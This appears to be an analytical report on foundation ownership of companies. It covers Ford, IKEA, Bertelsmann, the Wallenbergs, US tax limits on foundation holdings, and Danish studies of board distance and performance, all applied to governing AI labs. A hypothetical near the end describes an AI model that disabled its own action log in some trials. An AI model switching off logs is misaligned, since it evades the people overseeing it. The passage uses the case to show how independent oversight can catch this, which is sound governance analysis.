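In 1935 Congress raised the top rate of estate tax to 70%. Henry Ford and his son Edsel soon divided the shares of the Ford Motor Company into two classes, so that only one share in twenty carried a vote. Edsel set up the Ford Foundation in 1936. After he died in 1943 and Henry in 1947, the foundation came to own nearly nine-tenths of the company's capital, all in nonvoting shares. The family kept the voting shares and avoided a tax bill of hundreds of millions of dollars.

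Edsel's son, Henry Ford II, ran the company and for some years also headed the foundation. But his position at the company did not depend on the foundation, and he would have kept it even if the trustees had removed him from their board.

The foundation wanted to spread its investments, and in January 1956 it sold about a fifth of its Ford shares to the public. The new shareholders received votes, so the family had to give up its monopoly on voting. In return, the family received proportionally more new shares than the foundation did, and a special class of stock that carries 40% of the votes as long as the family holds enough of it. The family still has that stock, although it represents only about 2% of the company's capital.

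The Ford Foundation sold its last Ford shares in 1974. Henry Ford II resigned as a trustee two years later, complaining that the foundation had too little regard for the capitalism that had paid for it. By then the family had lost its influence over the foundation but still controlled the company.

### Ingvar Kamprad's two foundations

In 1982 Ingvar Kamprad, the founder of IKEA, transferred both the votes and the capital of the company that runs most of its stores to a Dutch foundation, the Stichting Ingka Foundation, which still owns the whole company. *The Economist* reported in 2006 that a five-person committee chaired by Kamprad controlled the foundation. The committee appointed the holding company's board and took most decisions by simple majority. When a member left, the other four chose the replacement.

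Three of Kamprad's colleagues could therefore have outvoted him, but they never had much reason to, and nobody outside the committee could. A Dutch court can dismiss a foundation's directors, but only for serious failings such as mismanagement.

Kamprad had a second source of control. A separate company, Inter IKEA, owns the IKEA brand and store concept and charges the stores 3% of their sales for using them. The Interogo Foundation in Liechtenstein owns Inter IKEA. The public knew nothing about the foundation until Swedish television reported on it in 2011, and Kamprad then acknowledged that his family controlled it. If the Dutch guardians had turned against him, their stores would still have depended on a licence from his family's foundation. In 2013, at 87, he left Inter IKEA's board and his son Mathias became its chairman.

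The founder of an AI lab could copy this arrangement. A foundation with an impressive mission could own the company that sells the lab's products, while a second body controlled by the founder could own the models and license them to that company. Anyone assessing such a lab would need to find out who owns the technology as well as who owns the company.

### Bertelsmann and the Mohn family

Reinhard Mohn, who rebuilt the German publisher Bertelsmann after the Second World War, founded a charity, the Bertelsmann Stiftung, in 1977 and gave it most of the company's capital in 1993. The Stiftung and two smaller foundations now hold 80.9% of the capital, and the Mohn family holds the other 19.1%. The journalist Thomas Schuler, a critic of the foundation, has estimated that the transfer saved more than €2 billion in tax.

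A separate company, the Bertelsmann Verwaltungsgesellschaft (BVG), controls all the votes at the shareholders' meeting, so neither the charity nor the family votes these shares directly. Family members and outsiders sit on its steering committee. Reinhard's widow, Liz Mohn, led it until 2021, when their son Christoph took over. He was already chairman of Bertelsmann's supervisory board, which appoints and dismisses its managers.

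Bertelsmann's formal structure resembles Bosch's, but the Bosch family has only about 7% of the votes, while the Mohn family leads the BVG, which has all of Bertelsmann's votes. The BVG's outside members might in principle unite against the family, although according to German press accounts the family's spokesperson has a veto. The charity cannot remove anyone from the company, and members of the Mohn family have also sat on the charity's board.

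The family has used its power against both managers and investors. In 2002 Bertelsmann's chief executive, Thomas Middelhoff, lost his job after clashing with the family over his plans for a stock market listing. At the time a Belgian investment company, Groupe Bruxelles Lambert, owned a quarter of Bertelsmann and had the right to demand a listing. In 2006 Bertelsmann paid €4.5 billion to buy it out, then sold its music publishing business to help reduce the debt. These decisions kept Bertelsmann independent, as Reinhard Mohn had wanted, but they also kept his family in charge, and outsiders can't tell which reason mattered more.

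### The case for the Wallenbergs

Defenders of family influence often point to Sweden's Wallenbergs. Knut and Alice Wallenberg, who had no children, endowed a foundation for research and education in 1917. Together with two smaller Wallenberg foundations, it owns about 23% of the capital and half of the votes in Investor, a listed holding company with large stakes in the engineering companies Atlas Copco and ABB and the bank SEB. The foundations have more votes than capital because they mainly own shares with a full vote each, while most of Investor's shares carry a tenth of a vote. Family members lead the largest foundation and have chaired Investor and several of its companies.

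Most of the dividends go to Swedish science. Eldar and Ørberg note that Swedish courts expect a tax-exempt foundation to spend about 80% of its net return on its charitable purpose. The family's own shareholdings are small by comparison, so its members gain influence, salaries and prestige from the arrangement, but not the fortune.

The argument for the Wallenbergs is that a company does better with a familiar owner. Relatives who grew up with the business understand it and stay for decades, and their reputation suffers if it fails. Block and colleagues found some support for this in Germany, where foundation-owned companies with a founding-family member in management or on the supervisory board had better accounting results than those without one. Companies owned by family foundations, which exist to support the founder's relatives, also did better than those owned by charitable foundations.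 Block and colleagues suggest that the people who run charitable foundations may lack the knowledge or motivation to supervise managers.

However, relatives may be more inclined to stay with a company that is already doing well, and profit is a poor measure of whether a company has kept to a social mission. The Wallenbergs show that a family can hold power through a foundation for more than a century while most of the money goes to the public. But it is unclear how anyone would replace a lazy or reckless generation, since relatives lead the foundation that would have to act. Investor's other shareholders have half of the votes and provide some check, but Ingka and Bertelsmann have no equivalent.

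### What the US Treasury found in 1965

The United States was less willing to trust founding families. *The 1969 Private Foundation Law* (Troyer, 2000) quotes a congressional committee's complaint that families with large businesses often set up foundations "to keep control of the business in the family after death". In the early 1960s Wright Patman, a Texas congressman, investigated more than 500 foundations. *The Patman Report*, a law review comment from the time, lists foundations' control of businesses as one of the three main areas he wanted to reform.

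The US Treasury Department (1965) then ran its own survey of about 1,300 foundations. About 180 owned at least 10% of a class of shares in a company, and 40 owned a company outright. In 121 of the 180 cases, the donor or people connected with the donor also held shares in the same company, and together with the foundation they had at least 20% of the votes.

The Treasury described two methods that families used. Some gave voting shares to a foundation they controlled and later passed control of the foundation to their children. Others, like the Fords, gave away non-voting shares and left the voting ones to their children. Both methods were publicly known, and the Treasury quoted a 1960 *Business Week* article that said "The real motive behind most private foundations is keeping control of wealth".

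The Treasury complained mainly that charities often received little from such gifts. One family claimed almost $2 million in tax deductions for shares that paid its foundation less than $5,000 a year from 1958 to 1961, and nothing in the next two years. Another foundation had put almost all its money into preferred shares of a company half owned by the foundation's managers. The foundation kept the shares as the company declined, and by 1962 they were almost worthless. An independent board might have sold early, but a sale could have hurt the managers' own investment.

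Even an honest donor faced such conflicts. A donor who ran the company might want it to keep its profits and pay relatives well, while the foundation needed dividends and low salaries. The Treasury thought it unrealistic to expect such a donor to decide as an outsider would.

It also acknowledged that most foundations did their work without abusing the tax system. Byrnes (2004), in *Private Foundation's Topsy Turvy Road*, accordingly groups its report with the inquiries that treated foundations mildly, in contrast to the hostile congressional ones. But the Treasury's remedies were not mild. It proposed three that bear on control:

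- A foundation could not own 20% or more of an unrelated business.
- A donor who gave away shares in a company but kept control of it would get no tax deduction until that control ended or the foundation disposed of the shares or used them directly in its charitable work.
- After a foundation's first 25 years, the donor and people connected with the donor could hold no more than a quarter of the seats on its board.

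The Treasury justified the third proposal by arguing that a donor's energy and ideas are worth most when a foundation is new and are lost when the donor dies, while the opportunities for abuse remain. It admitted that a donor could get around the rule for a while by appointing friends and neighbours, but it expected their loyalty to fade eventually.

### The limit on business holdings

Before 1969 the tax authorities had to deal with family control case by case, and each decision required a detailed investigation. The regulations required a charity to show that it did not operate for the benefit of "private interests such as the creator or his family" (quoted in a 1967 ruling reproduced in Tax Notes, 2017). In that ruling, the authorities refused tax exemption to a foundation whose trustees were its creator's relatives, because its investments had helped the family at the charity's expense.

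In 1969 Congress rejected the 25-year rule but adopted a version of the cap on business holdings. Under section 4943 of the tax code, a private foundation (roughly, a charity that depends on one or a few large donors) and its insiders may together own no more than 20% of a company's voting shares. The insiders include large donors, the foundation's managers and their relatives, so if a founder keeps 15%, the foundation can own at most 5%. The limit rises to 35% if an unrelated party has effective control of the company.

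Congress also blocked the Ford method. A foundation may hold non-voting shares only if its insiders have no more than 20% of the votes.

The penalties give a foundation little choice but to comply. Suppose a foundation owns half of a company worth $1 billion and its insiders own nothing. The foundation is 30 percentage points over the limit, an excess worth $300 million. It first owes a tax of 10% of that excess, or $30 million. If it still does not sell, it owes a second tax of 200%, or $600 million.

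The limit bars a foundation from controlling a company, whether it has an honest, independent board or serves as a family's tax shelter.

### The Newman's Own exception

The actor Paul Newman left his food company, Newman's Own, to a foundation when he died in 2008. The foundation had five years to sell most of it, and the tax authorities gave it five more. Congress rescued it in February 2018, a few months before the deadline, by adopting the terms of a bill called the Philanthropic Enterprise Act. A private foundation may now control a business if it meets these conditions:

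- It owns all the voting shares and did not buy them.
- The business pays all its net operating income to the foundation, apart from a reasonable reserve, within 120 days of the end of the year.
- No large donor or donor's relative is a director, manager or employee of the business.
- Most of the foundation's board members are neither directors or officers of the business nor relatives of a large donor.

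Eldar and Ørberg criticise the exception as too narrow. A company under these rules cannot sell voting shares to investors and can keep little of its profit for growth. Novo Nordisk could not have qualified, and neither could any AI lab that needs outside capital. But the exception addresses founder control more directly than anything in Danish or German law, because it bars the donor from working for the company.

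A second exception covers investments that a foundation makes mainly for a charitable purpose, with profit only incidental. In theory it could suit a company with a social mission, but Eldar and Ørberg know of no private foundation that has used it to take control of such a company, probably because the foundation must monitor the spending closely and risks penalties if it makes a mistake.

### Who falls outside the limit

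The 1969 limit applies to private foundations but not to many other organisations. A public charity, which gets its money from many donors or belongs to a category such as schools and hospitals, can own a whole company. OpenAI's nonprofit qualified as a public charity, so it could control the company it created in 2019. The Hershey trust is exempt because it counts as a supporting organisation, a charity attached to another charity, in this case the school. Congress extended the limit to some supporting organisations in 2006, but most remain exempt.

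Social-welfare organisations are also exempt, as are purpose trusts that claim no charitable status. A founder gets no tax deduction for giving shares to such a trust, and the gift may be taxable, so it makes sense to give the trust only a few shares that carry all the votes. Patagonia's founder did this, and his family and its advisers still oversee the trust.

The result is rather arbitrary because the legal rules depend on where an organization's money comes from and what tax status it has, which have little to do with who controls it. A founder who is not allowed to run a company through a private foundation can run the same company through a purpose trust, with fewer rules about who sits on its board.

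### Donors or investors

Critics of founder control object that the public pays for it through lost tax but has no say in it. A family that keeps control through ordinary shares must eventually pay estate tax on them, and each generation may have to sell some. A foundation can exist indefinitely and owes no estate tax, so a family can keep control through one even when there is no longer any evidence that the family uses that control well.

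Eldar and Ørberg think the law is too strict with donors. They argue that a donor who has given the shares away cannot profit from them and has every reason to want the gift used well. They point out that Germany and Switzerland let founders dominate foundation boards and that foundations there seem to work well. They also cite research by the law professor Brian Galle, who found that foundation managers tend to depart from donors' wishes once the donors are dead. They argue that outside investors are the greater danger, because investors profit directly if a company drops its mission.

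Their example is Elon Musk, who gave large sums to OpenAI's nonprofit. They see nothing wrong with such a donor sitting on the nonprofit's board, where his experience might be useful. They would object only if he had also invested in the company, because he could then use the charity's money to increase the value of his own shares.

They also dismiss much of the evidence behind the 1969 law as anecdotal, and point out that Congress had not yet passed strict rules against self-dealing. The criticism is fair, because the Treasury's survey shows how often families kept control but not how often they misused it. The Treasury's worst cases also fit Eldar and Ørberg's theory better than its own, because the donors still owned part of the company. A rule against guardians with a financial stake would have covered most of those cases.

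But their evidence that founder control is harmless is also thin. It is a general impression that German and Swiss foundations work well, and it comes mostly from companies in the income-generating model, where a founder who helps the business prosper also helps the charity. The founder of a company with a social mission may have to choose between the mission and the business.

### When the founder is also the chief executive

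Eldar and Ørberg test for a financial stake. Suppose the founder of an AI lab gives away all her shares but stays on as chief executive and sits on the foundation's board. She passes their test, even though one of the foundation's most important decisions is whether she should keep her job, and she has a personal interest in that decision.

Besides money, the founder could lose influence over a powerful technology, a place in history and perhaps the chance to beat a rival she distrusts. Sincere belief in the mission may make the problem worse. A founder who thinks only she can be trusted to build AI safely will see any attempt to remove her as a threat to the mission and feel justified in resisting it.

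Sam Altman came close to this position at OpenAI. He was chief executive, sat on the board of the nonprofit that supervised him and held no shares in the company directly. Eldar and Ørberg argue that the board failed to dismiss him in 2023 mainly because of the power of Microsoft, the largest outside investor. Microsoft's role was important, but a rule that kept investors off the nonprofit's board would have changed little, because no Microsoft representative sat on it and the rule would not have excluded Altman.

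Their argument is much stronger for a founder who has left management. She has no job to protect, she knows what the company promised, and she may notice mission drift before anyone else. If she were barred from the foundation's board because she once gave it money, the foundation would lose a good guardian. The Newman's Own conditions are roughly right, since they keep donors out of the company but allow them on the foundation's board.

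If a founder who is chief executive chose most of the guardians, leaving the room when they discuss her would not be enough, because they may owe her their positions and share her view of events. Denmark's minimum of one-third independent members would not solve this, since the other members could outvote them. The Treasury's limit of a quarter would have left the founder's side with two seats on a board of nine, but only after 25 years, which is far too late for a technology that changes every few months.

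### Locking in a purpose or a person

The cases suggest some questions to ask about any company that claims its foundation protects a mission:

- **Who can dismiss the chief executive against his or her will?** At Ford, the foundation could not do so even when it owned most of the company.
- **Can the chief executive, or a relative, remove or outvote those people first?** A right to appoint guardians matters more than a seat among them.
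- **Does the charter give powers to named people or a family?** If it does, they should end on a fixed date or when the founder leaves.
- **Who owns the brand, the technology and anything else the company cannot work without?** IKEA's stores depended on a second foundation.
- **Can anyone outside the founder's circle go to court if the guardians ignore the purpose?** The employees of Zeiss can challenge changes to its statute, for example.
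- **Could the guardians replace everyone who runs the company and still keep the purpose?** If the leaders could more easily drop the purpose and keep their jobs, the foundation protects the leaders.

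## The distance between foundation board and company managers

A foundation that keeps founders and managers off its board excludes the people who usually know most about the company. Every controlling body must decide how many of its members should also sit on the company's board. If all of them do, the foundation is well informed, but its members have to judge decisions they made as company directors. Having no shared members makes the foundation independent, though it may then learn only what the managers report.

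Hansmann and Thomsen (2013), in *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership*, call the degree of separation between a foundation's board and its company's managers "managerial distance". At one extreme, the same people sit on the foundation's board and the company's board, and the foundation has no staff or office. The directors sometimes declare that they are acting for the company and sometimes for the foundation. At the other extreme, the boards have no members in common, and the foundation has its own chief executive, staff and offices and controls several companies.

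Closeness to managers can distort a foundation board's judgment. Managers who often meet the guardians can lobby them. Guardians who are also company directors may come to identify with the company, and anyone who has approved a plan tends to notice evidence that it is working.

But a distant board may not know enough to act. Hansmann and Thomsen doubt that a board living and meeting in Tahiti could govern a Danish company well. The Danish guardians they studied were 64 years old on average and earned about $13,600 a year, roughly a third of what directors of listed companies earned. People appointed on those terms are unlikely to investigate a company by themselves.

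### How Hansmann and Thomsen measured distance

Hansmann and Thomsen began with a list of about 1,100 Danish industrial foundations. They selected 113 companies outside finance that had at least 50 employees, DKK 30 million in assets or DKK 40 million in sales, and in which a foundation held more than half the votes. They collected data for 2003 to 2008 and gave each company one point for each of these features:

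- No more than two of the company's directors sit on the foundation's board.
- Someone other than the foundation owns part of the company.
- The outside owners' shares trade on the stock exchange.
- The foundation owns more than one company.
- The foundation and the company have different addresses.
- The foundation's charter states a general charitable purpose, rather than a narrow one or none.

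Hansmann and Thomsen included some factors that have little to do with distance in the ordinary sense because they expected these to make guardians look at the company as an outsider would. A share price gives guardians an outside valuation that is hard to ignore, a second company gives them a comparison, and a charitable purpose gives them a use for the profits.

The average score was 2.2 out of 6. To see whether higher scores went with higher profits, Hansmann and Thomsen estimated an equation of this form:

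return on assets = *a* + *b* × distance score + effects of size, debt, industry and year + error

Return on assets, a company's profit before interest and tax as a percentage of everything it owns, averaged 5.1%. The estimate of *b* was 0.99, so an extra point on the index was associated with a return almost one percentage point higher. For a company with assets of DKK 1 billion, that is about DKK 10 million more profit a year. The standard error was 0.34, which implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.3 to 1.7.

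Separate boards and outside ownership seemed to matter most, and a general charitable purpose hardly at all. Hansmann and Thomsen used a slightly different index in their 2018 revision and found a similar overall association (1.1 points), but no single feature clearly stood out.

### A little overlap

The most useful result for anyone designing a foundation concerns the overlap between the two boards.

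| Company directors as a share of the foundation's board | Share of observations | Average return on assets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 3.5% |
| Up to 25% | 16% | 9.4% |
| 25–50% | 17% | 4.5% |
| 50–75% | 18% | 4.0% |
| 75–100% | 3% | 4.5% |
| All | 39% | 4.0% |

A typical foundation board had six members, so an overlap of up to 25% usually meant one shared director. Hansmann and Thomsen suggest that this overlap keeps the foundation's board independent but informed. Companies that shared no directors with their foundation did no better than those whose board was identical to the foundation's.

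These are simple averages, and the groups are small. The observations with no overlap come from about eight companies, and those with a little overlap from about 17. Returns also do not rise steadily as overlap falls. One group did very well and the others earned about 4%, so a few unusually profitable companies could account for much of the pattern.

Hansmann and Thomsen also looked at how distance might raise profits, and found a possible explanation in chief executive turnover. Only about 6.5% of the companies changed their chief executive in a given year, which is low by international standards. Each extra point on the index nearly doubled the odds of a change. Companies with high scores were also more likely to change their chief executive when profits were poor, while at companies with a score of zero, poor profits made no clear difference. Some of these changes may have been retirements,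 which the data did not distinguish from dismissals.

### How well the result holds up

Hansmann and Thomsen repeated the analysis in many ways. The table gives the main estimate and some of the more informative checks.

| Version of the analysis | Extra return per index point (percentage points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 0.99 | 0.34 |
| Allowing for board size and managers' seats on the boards | 0.79 | 0.40 |
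| Larger half of the companies only | 1.16 | 0.39 |
| Without companies listed on the stock exchange | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| Only companies wholly owned by the foundation | 0.09 | 0.65 |
| Distance in 1998 and returns in 2003–2008 | 1.16 | 0.48 |
| Each company compared only with itself over time (2018 revision) | 0.06 | 0.98 |

The association almost disappeared among wholly owned companies. Hansmann and Thomsen conclude that distance has strong effects when a company also has outside owners. That may be right, but the estimate for wholly owned companies is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one in the full sample.

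The last row has a similar weakness. Comparing each company with itself over time rules out permanent traits, such as a famous brand, that might explain both its profits and its governance. The association disappeared in this comparison, but few companies' scores changed much in five years, so the comparison could have missed a real effect of distance. Nearly all the evidence therefore comes from comparing different companies with one another.

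Later research casts doubt on one part of the index, the idea that a share price makes guardians better owners. *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (Schröder and Thomsen, 2025) compared listed and unlisted foundation-owned companies in an international sample and found that the unlisted ones invested more and were more profitable. Schröder and Thomsen suggest that outside shareholders' demand for short-term earnings may weaken the advantages of foundation ownership.

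### Whether profit came first

Profitability may lead to distance. A profitable company can more easily list its shares, pay outside directors and give its foundation a separate office, and it may use its profits to buy a second company. Hansmann and Thomsen acknowledge this, but argue that distance explains at least a substantial part of the association.

Their main argument is that foundations had mostly acquired their board structures by accident. Guardians said they had given the matter little thought, and the structures often reflected the founder's family and friends. Until 2011, Danish law even required most board members of a foundation that owned a bank to sit on the bank's board. Only six of the 17 savings banks that became companies under this system after 1988 survived to 2009, and Parliament dropped the requirement after several failed in the financial crisis. The banks are weak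 evidence for separating the two boards, though, because unlike the other companies, they also lacked a successful founder whose work the guardians wanted to continue.

Hansmann and Thomsen also used data from 1998 to check whether distance or profits came first. Distance in 1998 predicted profits several years later, but profits in 1998 did not predict greater distance later. In the revised study, companies that were more profitable in 1998 had slightly lower distance scores later. This is only weak evidence against the idea that profits create distance, because profits in 1998 did not predict the same companies' later profits either. A single year's figure was probably too erratic to predict anything.

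The association between distance and return is therefore real in these data, and distance may well be part of the cause, but a foundation should not expect to gain a percentage point of return by moving its office.

### Guardians as "virtual owners"

Hansmann and Thomsen's explanation is that distance turns guardians into "virtual owners". Guardians cannot keep the company's profits, but a distant board, like an outside investor, sees results instead of daily operations and has to decide whether the managers responsible for them should stay.

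Distance could help in two ways. It may protect guardians from lobbying and from attachment to their own past decisions, so that they monitor the company better. It may also change what they want, because people tend to adopt the goals of a role they have accepted, and a guardian who is not a company director has only one role. Hansmann and Thomsen add in the 2018 revision that guardians often describe their job as carrying out the founder's wishes, almost as if they were his heirs. The data cannot separate these explanations, but only a change in motives would help explain why guardians with no financial stake do about as well as owners who have one.

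The idea may also explain why most studies of ordinary companies find that independent directors make no difference to profits. Those directors still sit on the company's own board, whereas a foundation's guardians belong to a different organisation and owe their loyalty to it. Danish prosecutors have charged some guardians with favouring the company at the foundation's expense.

### Why a mission is harder to see from a distance

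Return on assets does not measure loyalty to a mission. The two largely coincide in what Eldar and Ørberg call the income-generating model, but they can conflict in a socially oriented company such as an AI lab. A virtual owner who cares about returns might be the wrong guardian for a lab that is supposed to give up profit for safety. Two of the index's six features, outside shareholders and a stock market listing, could add to this problem by keeping the guardians' attention on profit.

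Distance also keeps more information from a board focused on mission than from one focused on profit. Board members can follow a company's profits in its accounts without ever visiting it. But to learn whether a lab tested a model properly, they have to rely on the lab's own staff, whose reports usually reach them through the managers.

More encouragingly, if people adopt the goals of their role, guardians whose only job is to protect a mission may become devoted to it. Hansmann and Thomsen's study does not test this, because it does not measure how faithfully a company served a social purpose.

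### A decision about a risky product

Suppose a foundation controls an AI lab and can veto its product releases. The managers want to release a model that runs customers' computer systems without supervision. In three of 1,000 trial tasks, the model switched off the log of its actions. The engineers who ran the trials want another six weeks to find out why, but the managers have promised investors a launch this month.

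If the boards are identical, the guardians are also the lab's directors. They have heard the head of testing describe the failures, and they know that the engineers want more time. But they also approved the budget and the launch date, several own shares in the lab, and most will gain from the launch. After they all vote yes as the company's board, they vote again as the foundation's board.

If the boards are separate, none of the guardians has approved the launch or owns shares. If they had no staff, the chief executive would probably send them a summary and report, accurately, that 99.7% of the trials passed without incident. But this foundation employs two researchers, who have a right to read the raw results and talk to the engineers without a manager present. The researchers discover that all three failures occurred in the only 50 trials that lasted more than a day. The failure rate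 on long tasks is therefore 6%, and most customers want the model for long tasks. The guardians now have a good reason to order the six-week delay.

The researchers have interests too. They may hope for a better-paid job at the lab, which could lead them to favour release. They may also recommend delay too readily, because they would take the blame if a release they had cleared did harm but get no thanks for a successful launch. Still, these interests favour different decisions, whereas almost everyone on the identical boards stands to gain from the release.

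The researchers are useful only because they have a right of access. If the managers could choose which results the researchers saw, the guardians would get only a longer version of the chief executive's summary. The proposed European model law would give guardians a reason to insist on access, because it would require a foundation's board to oversee its subsidiary companies as well as the foundation itself (Philea, 2026).

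One director who sits on both boards could do some of the same work more cheaply by telling the other guardians about the failures and the engineers' request. That director may already have voted for the launch at the company, so the foundation could ask him or her to describe the trials and then hold its own vote without that director.

Employing staff does not guarantee independence either. About a third of the foundations in the 2018 revision had their own chief executive, and those foundations' companies earned 2.8 percentage points less than the others after allowing for size, age, industry and the distance score. Hansmann and Thomsen suggest that someone who deals with a company full-time may come to identify with it and persuade the foundation's board to do the same. Lower profits would not by themselves mean worse oversight of safety, but researchers who spend every day with a lab's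 engineers could lose their detachment in the same way. The foundation could replace them every few years, though each newcomer would need time to learn how the lab works.

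## Survival, profit and social record of foundation-owned companies

The research on managerial distance compares foundation-owned companies with one another. Other studies examine whether these companies last longer, earn more or behave better than companies with ordinary owners. Much of this evidence is Danish, because Denmark has many foundation-owned companies and keeps a register of the foundations that control them.

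### Stability and survival

*Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) compares 394 Danish foundation-owned companies with about 50,000 others from 2003 to 2012, all outside finance. The foundation-owned companies were much larger, averaging 817 employees against 38, so the estimates below control for size, profitability and industry. Two of the columns limit the comparison to large companies or family companies.

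| Difference at foundation-owned companies | Against all others | Against large companies | Against family companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation in the largest owner's stake (percentage points) | −3.5 | −2.7 | −2.6 |
| Odds of closing or merging in a given year | −36% | −58% | −29% (could be chance) |
| Managers leaving per year | −0.07 | −0.08 | −0.03 (weak evidence) |
| Share of assets financed by the owners' money (percentage points) | +11 | +8 | +6 |
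| Index of long-term behaviour, from 0 to 1 | +0.012 | +0.007 | +0.010 |

The first row mostly confirms that foundations keep their shares, as their charters usually require. The fourth row shows that foundation-owned companies borrow less, which helps them survive a bad year but leaves them less money for expansion. The last row is an index of nine accounting measures, such as research spending, job cuts and the length of loans, and its differences are statistically significant but tiny.

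To estimate how long companies last, Thomsen and colleagues used the Kaplan–Meier method. If *n* companies reach a given age and *d* of them close at that age, the chance of getting past it is 1 − *d*/*n*. Multiplying these chances together gives the probability of surviving beyond any age:

*S*(*t*) = (1 − *d*₁/*n*₁) × (1 − *d*₂/*n*₂) × … × (1 − *d*ₜ/*n*ₜ)

By this measure, 30% of foundation-owned companies survive beyond the age of 40, against 10% of the others.

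Part of that gap arises before any foundation exists. A founder typically gives a company away when it is mature, perhaps 30 years after starting it, so companies that failed earlier never join the foundation-owned group. Thomsen and colleagues therefore also compared companies that had reached 30. Of these, 80% of the ordinary companies had gone by age 60, compared with 30% of the foundation-owned ones. This comparison is fairer, though a company given away at 50 still had to survive the previous 20 years to be in the foundation-owned group. Mergers also count as deaths, so a ban on a foundation selling its company will raise measured survival even if the business is no stronger.

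Danish founders often made the company's survival their first aim, and on this evidence they have largely achieved it. Survival would be a poor measure of an AI lab's success, because the lab could last for decades after dropping its safety commitments.

### How often managers leave

After adjusting for the number of managers who could leave, Thomsen and colleagues found that foundation-owned companies had 0.07 fewer manager departures a year than other companies, or about one fewer every 14 years at each company. Without that adjustment, foundation-owned companies had more departures, 0.13 a year against 0.07, because they had more managers.

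The difference disappeared after a loss-making year, which raised the number of departures in the following year by 0.11 at foundation-owned companies and by about 0.03 at other companies. Departures rose less at family companies, perhaps because owners who manage a company find it hard to dismiss themselves or their relatives. Among large companies alone, the extra increase at foundation-owned companies was smaller and could have been due to chance.

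Thomsen and colleagues interpret the low turnover as patience. It could also reflect neglect, since overseers who never examine a manager's work will rarely replace anyone, and the data do not separate dismissals from resignations and retirements. The reaction to losses is some evidence against simple neglect, as is the finding that companies more distant from their foundation changed chief executives more readily when profits were poor.

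However, both findings concern poor profits, which even inattentive guardians are likely to notice. If an AI lab's leaders cut safety testing, the lab might report a higher profit that year, and guardians who replace managers only after losses would see no reason to act.

Some foundations are weak overseers by design. Dutch companies often set up a foundation to hold votes as a defence against takeover, and managers may control or influence it. One such foundation held 63% of the votes at the retailer Ahold. In his 2018 review of the international evidence, Thomsen says this structure played a role in an accounting scandal there.

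### Profit

The same review concludes that foundation-owned companies perform "roughly" on a par with others. It covers these comparisons, among others:

| Companies studied | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sample from the 300 largest Danish companies outside finance, 1982–92 | Family-owned and investor-owned companies | No significant difference in returns or sales growth; steadier earnings |
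| 20 foundation-controlled companies listed in Copenhagen, 1996–99 | Other companies on the same exchange | Similar share returns, profitability and market value |
| All Danish foundation-owned companies, 2000–12 | Other Danish companies | Lower average return on assets; large ones beat their peers, small ones fell behind |
| 26 listed Swedish companies | Other listed companies | Better returns on investment than companies with scattered shareholders, similar to those with another large owner |
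| Danish companies that changed to foundation ownership | Similar companies that did not | No significant effect on performance |

The last comparison, by Kuhn and Thomsen, is the most useful for judging cause and effect because it follows the same companies before and after the change in ownership. It gives a founder little reason to expect profit to rise or fall.

Slower growth is a clearer disadvantage. From 2000 to 2012, Danish foundation-owned companies grew by 4.8% a year and others by 6.7%. Over twelve years, those rates compound to about 76% and 118%. Thomsen suggests that foundations avoid mergers that would dilute their control and dislike borrowing to pay for acquisitions. An AI lab that avoided dilution and debt in the same way would struggle to pay for computing power.

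The German results are somewhat weaker. Draheim and Franke (2017), in *Foundation owned firms*, compared German foundation-owned companies with similar companies, mostly family-owned, from 2003 to 2012. The foundation-owned ones earned a slightly lower return on assets, but their returns also varied less. Draheim and Franke took both into account by calculating a Sharpe ratio for each company:

(average return on assets − risk-free rate) / standard deviation of return on assets

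Suppose safe government bonds pay 2%. A company that earns 6% on average with a standard deviation of 4 points has a ratio of 1, and so does one that earns 5% with a standard deviation of 3 points. On this measure, foundation ownership made no significant difference.

Draheim and Franke also found that foundation-owned companies used more labour than similar companies but paid about the same wages. They suspect that employees gain influence when no owner presses for profit. As evidence, they point out that German laws giving employees seats on company boards have similar effects on staffing and returns.

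Investors seem to prefer foundations to own smaller stakes in companies. Achleitner and colleagues, whose work Thomsen summarises, examined 52 announcements about foundations' stakes in listed German companies. Share prices rose on the 22 announcements that a foundation was reducing its stake, but did not fall significantly on the 30 that a foundation was increasing its stake. Hershey's share price also rose, by much more, in response to its trust's plan to sell.

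Researchers disagree about whether charitable foundations make worse owners than family foundations. In a sample of 136 German companies, Block and colleagues found that return on assets was about three percentage points lower under charitable foundations. They acknowledge that this may be because owners of weaker companies are more likely to choose a charitable foundation. Schröder and Thomsen found no significant difference in return on assets in an international sample, and higher profits relative to sales under charitable foundations. The disagreement matters for AI labs because their foundations would have a public purpose.

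### The most favourable profit study

The 2025 paper by Schröder and Thomsen reports the strongest financial results. They compared 97 foundation-controlled listed companies with 199 others of similar size in the same industries from 2001 to 2020. The foundation-controlled companies' return on assets was 2.4 to 2.8 percentage points higher. The 95% confidence interval for the higher estimate is about 0.5 to 5 points.

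Investors also valued these companies more highly. Their average Tobin's q (the market value of a company's shares plus its debt, divided by its total assets) was 1.63 against 1.32. The advantage was larger in healthcare and drugs, where customers find quality hard to judge. This fits Hansmann's theory that people trust an organisation more when its controllers cannot take the profits for themselves, though a few very successful drug companies could produce the same pattern.

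The profit result depends partly on the measure used. Schröder and Thomsen mainly use profit before depreciation, which is the yearly cost of equipment wearing out. In one of their checks, foundation-owned companies had an advantage of 2.6 points on that measure but only 0.3 points after depreciation, too small to distinguish from zero. They report that other tests using profit after depreciation support their main result. Still, the paper is better evidence that foundation-owned companies are at least as profitable as others than that they are more profitable.

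### The social record

Schröder and Thomsen's *Foundation Ownership and Sustainability* (2025) compares the environmental, social and governance (ESG) scores of foundation-owned companies with those of similar-sized companies in the same industry from 2003 to 2020. Rating firms give these scores to listed companies. Thomsen's *How Foundation Ownership Drives Sustainable Success* puts the foundation-owned companies' ESG advantage at 7.7 to 8.3 percentage points across 28 countries.

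Foundation-owned companies scored especially well on cutting emissions, staff welfare, human rights and responsibility for their products, according to *Research*, Copenhagen Business School's summary of the findings. They also kept up their efforts during the 2008 financial crisis, when other companies cut back. Companies owned by charitable foundations tended to score higher than those owned by family foundations.

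Schröder and Thomsen set the threshold for foundation control at 10% in this study, half the level in their profit study, because fewer companies have ESG scores. Some of the foundations may therefore have had too few votes to direct their companies. Companies that already cared about their reputation may also have been more likely to become foundation-owned.

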